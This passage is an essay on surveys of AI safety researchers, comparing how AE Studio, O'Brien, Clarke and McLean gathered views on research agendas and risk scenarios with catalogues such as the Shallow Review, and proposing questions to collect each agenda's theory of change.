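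AE Studio's respondents had similar preferences when they rated groups of agendas from the 2023 Shallow Review on a scale from "very unpromising" to "very promising". They rated evaluations and interpretability highest, followed by attempts to control AI systems, attempts to have AI solve the problem, and theory. They also correctly predicted how other alignment researchers would rank the groups. They generally did not think that the field was on track to solve alignment, or that its agendas covered the plausible approaches well.

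One of the survey's ratings covered deception, model edits, value alignment and goal robustness together. The Shallow Review, which the survey was based on, gave separate theories of change for the agendas in such groups, so the survey is less specific about how each agenda is meant to help.

Berg and colleagues suspect that evaluations and interpretability are popular because researchers can make quick, measurable and prestigious progress in them. They think the field may be stuck with a locally optimal strategy and should explore more neglected approaches. AE Studio works on such approaches and expects most of them to belong to the unpopular theory group, so it has a stake in this explanation. Respondents may instead have favoured evaluations because they thought evaluations give companies and regulators a reason to act. Berg and colleagues asked no question that could distinguish between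 the two explanations.

Evidence from training programmes is thinner. In a comment on AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, an earlier version of the same post, MATS reported that applicants and interested mentors for its summer 2024 programme had similar priorities, with work on understanding existing models first and theory last. It gave no figures for the mentors and didn't mention their reasons. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* uses data from AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course for newcomers, but its purpose is to find out what stops people from becoming safety researchers.

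### Asking only about the danger

Clarke and colleagues asked about one part of a theory of change, the harm. Respondents had to imagine that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. They then estimated the probability that it had happened in each of these ways:

- A single hostile AI quickly became able to dominate the world.
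- Several AIs learned to seek influence and later turned on people.
- AIs pursued goals that were easy to measure instead of what people cared about.
- AI made a war between humans catastrophic.
- Somebody misused AI deliberately.
- Something else happened.

The median estimates for the five named scenarios were all between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and the median for "something else" was 20 per cent. Respondents disagreed a lot despite the similar medians, and for every scenario at least one person gave a probability of 70 per cent or more. They also weren't confident in their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds for a fair die).

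Some respondents described their other scenarios in comments, and most of these had never appeared in public. In a catalogue compiled from public information, research aimed at one of these dangers would appear to have no purpose, or the compilers would have to assign it a more familiar one.

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* was not meant to cover views on interventions, one of its authors explained in the comments. One reader matched each of the survey's scenarios with a research field, such as alignment or cooperation between AI systems, and calculated how important each field would be. An author objected that the scenarios and fields don't match one to one, since better cooperation could make both war and misaligned AI less likely.

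### What people write when they have space

Both surveys that rated research directions included free-text questions. Berg and colleagues asked what was neglected in alignment research and why, what a typical alignment researcher was like, and whether respondents had any other insights. O'Brien and colleagues asked how to measure progress on each topic. For each category, they asked about the most valuable challenge, missing topics and the main obstacles.

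Respondents could have explained a route to lower risk in any of these boxes, but they were not asked to. The question about obstacles comes closest because it mentions organisational and regulatory barriers, but it covers barriers to progress in the research area, not to the use of its results.

Some of the comments O'Brien and colleagues report mention possible side effects. One person worried that forecasting new abilities would help developers build more capable AI, which could cancel out the safety benefit. Others pointed out that tools for monitoring AI agents overlap with ordinary surveillance, and wanted funders to favour monitoring outside direct government control.

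Four topics in the report each have a paragraph headed "Why It Matters". The one on forecasting abilities explains that early warning would let people introduce safety measures and write policy before a dangerous ability appears. This is much closer to a theory of change than a score is, but it seems to be the report's own explanation, not one given by the researchers surveyed. The report lists finding the reasons behind their ratings as future research.

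McLean asked two questions that invited a full account of how research would lead to its intended outcome. In the first, interviewees imagined a world where the safety community had prevented a catastrophe, and explained what the community had done. In the second, about the best research direction, McLean asked "what is its theory of change?" and whether the work could backfire.

Ajeya Cotra's account of how safety work might prevent disaster shows what an interview can add to a catalogue. She hoped that developers would see from the trend in tests on earlier models that a future model would be dangerous, rather than find out by testing that model. They would then have time to improve security and to inform the government and their competitors, ideally following a plan they had already written. The Shallow Review's statement on capability evaluations lists the same users for the results,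 but it doesn't mention that the warning has to come early or that the developers need a plan.

Richard Ngo declined to give a theory of change for building institutions that do good science. "I can make up answers to this, but I mostly try not to," he said. He argued that understanding helps in ways nobody can predict, and that the history of science is full of failed plans and accidental discoveries. A few interviewees objected to the project itself because they thought people in AI safety already spent too much time on theories of impact.

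If Ngo is right, a detailed account of how basic research will help may be less honest than leaving the answer blank. A funder could reply that some basic research is more likely to help than the rest, and that researchers can say why they expect this without predicting each discovery. Ngo's preference for work that robustly advances knowledge is one such reason, though it doesn't identify who would use the work or what harm it would prevent.

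McLean's published results don't give each interviewee's full theory of change. McLean combines the suggested uses of interpretability into one list, often without identifying who suggested which. McLean also warns that if six people mentioned a view, the other 11 didn't necessarily disagree, since not every topic came up in every interview. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available to take part, although several interviewees criticised the institute.

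### Who answered, and how freely

AE Studio offered to donate $40 to a safety organisation for each eligible researcher who took part in its *Survey for alignment researchers!* In the comments, the company encouraged "anyone who is associated with alignment" to fill in the form. A reader who had given up partway through the survey later predicted that the respondents would be more junior and less busy than the phrase "alignment researcher" suggests.

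AE Studio answered that about 80 per cent of respondents had funding for their work and about 75 per cent had been doing it for more than a year. It also listed their employers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. These figures make it unlikely that most respondents were casual readers. But most were under 30, and a single respondent was enough to put an employer on the list, so the sample could still differ a lot from the field.

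O'Brien and colleagues told respondents at the start that the results would help guide funders. They had mainly invited people who had published on the topics, so many respondents were probably rating their own fields and had a reason to be generous. O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check for this bias because the survey was anonymous. However, at least some respondents rated topics within their expertise harshly. The 11 who rated embedded agency, which concerns agents that are part of the world they reason about, gave it 3.55 for importance and 3.09 for tractability, and several topics in deep learning theory scored lower.

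A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a post about another survey, remembered feeling uneasy about giving their genuine probabilities in an August 2020 survey, which seems to be the one by Clarke and colleagues. One person's memory can't show how common this unease was.

### Surveys compared with catalogues

Survey answers come directly from researchers, but this gives surveys only a limited advantage over catalogues, because the published results are often summaries too. Berg and colleagues had a language model summarise the free-text answers, but they also published the anonymised originals.

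Catalogues cover more of the field than surveys do, because a compiler can describe an agenda with three researchers even if none of them replies. O'Brien and colleagues had to leave 29 of their 105 topics out of the ranking, including every topic under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, because two or fewer people had rated them for importance or tractability. Respondents also suggested 16 research directions that weren't on the list.

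Anonymous survey answers are hard to combine with catalogue entries. A reader can compare Steven Byrnes's entry in the Shallow Review with his published plan because both have his name on them, but can't trace an anonymous score of 4 for debate to anyone's published plan. Researchers who check a draft catalogue entry are better placed than survey respondents to correct a particular theory of change, but they see only what the compilers have already written.

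### Questions that would collect a route

To collect each group's theory of change, the organisers of a survey would have to ask about the respondent's own project, in free text and before showing any suggested answers. The questions could be:

- Which agenda do you spend most of your time on, and what do you expect it to produce?
- Who outside your team would have to use the result, and have you asked them whether they want it?
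- What would they do differently because of it?
- Which harm would become less likely or less severe?
- What has to be true for this to work, and which of those conditions are you least sure of?
- Have you published this reasoning, and may we print your answer beside the agenda's name?

The organisers could invite the researchers named in a catalogue, which would also let them calculate a response rate. To get three answers for each of the 74 entries in the 2025 Shallow Review, they would have to invite about 29 people per entry at O'Brien's response rate, or more than 2,100 in total. At the rate Clarke and colleagues achieved, they would have to invite five or six per entry, or about 400 in total. Some agendas don't have 29 researchers, so personal requests would probably work better than a mass email.

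Written answers also take time. One person took 30 minutes to complete AE Studio's survey and estimated that skipping the optional text questions would have halved that. For the smallest agendas, printing the agenda's name would reveal who had answered, so the organisers couldn't promise anonymity. But some researchers will explain their views under their own names, as McLean's interviewees did.

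The form should also let researchers say that they have no particular route to lower risk in mind. Readers of a catalogue could then distinguish researchers who never claimed a route from those whose route the compilers missed.
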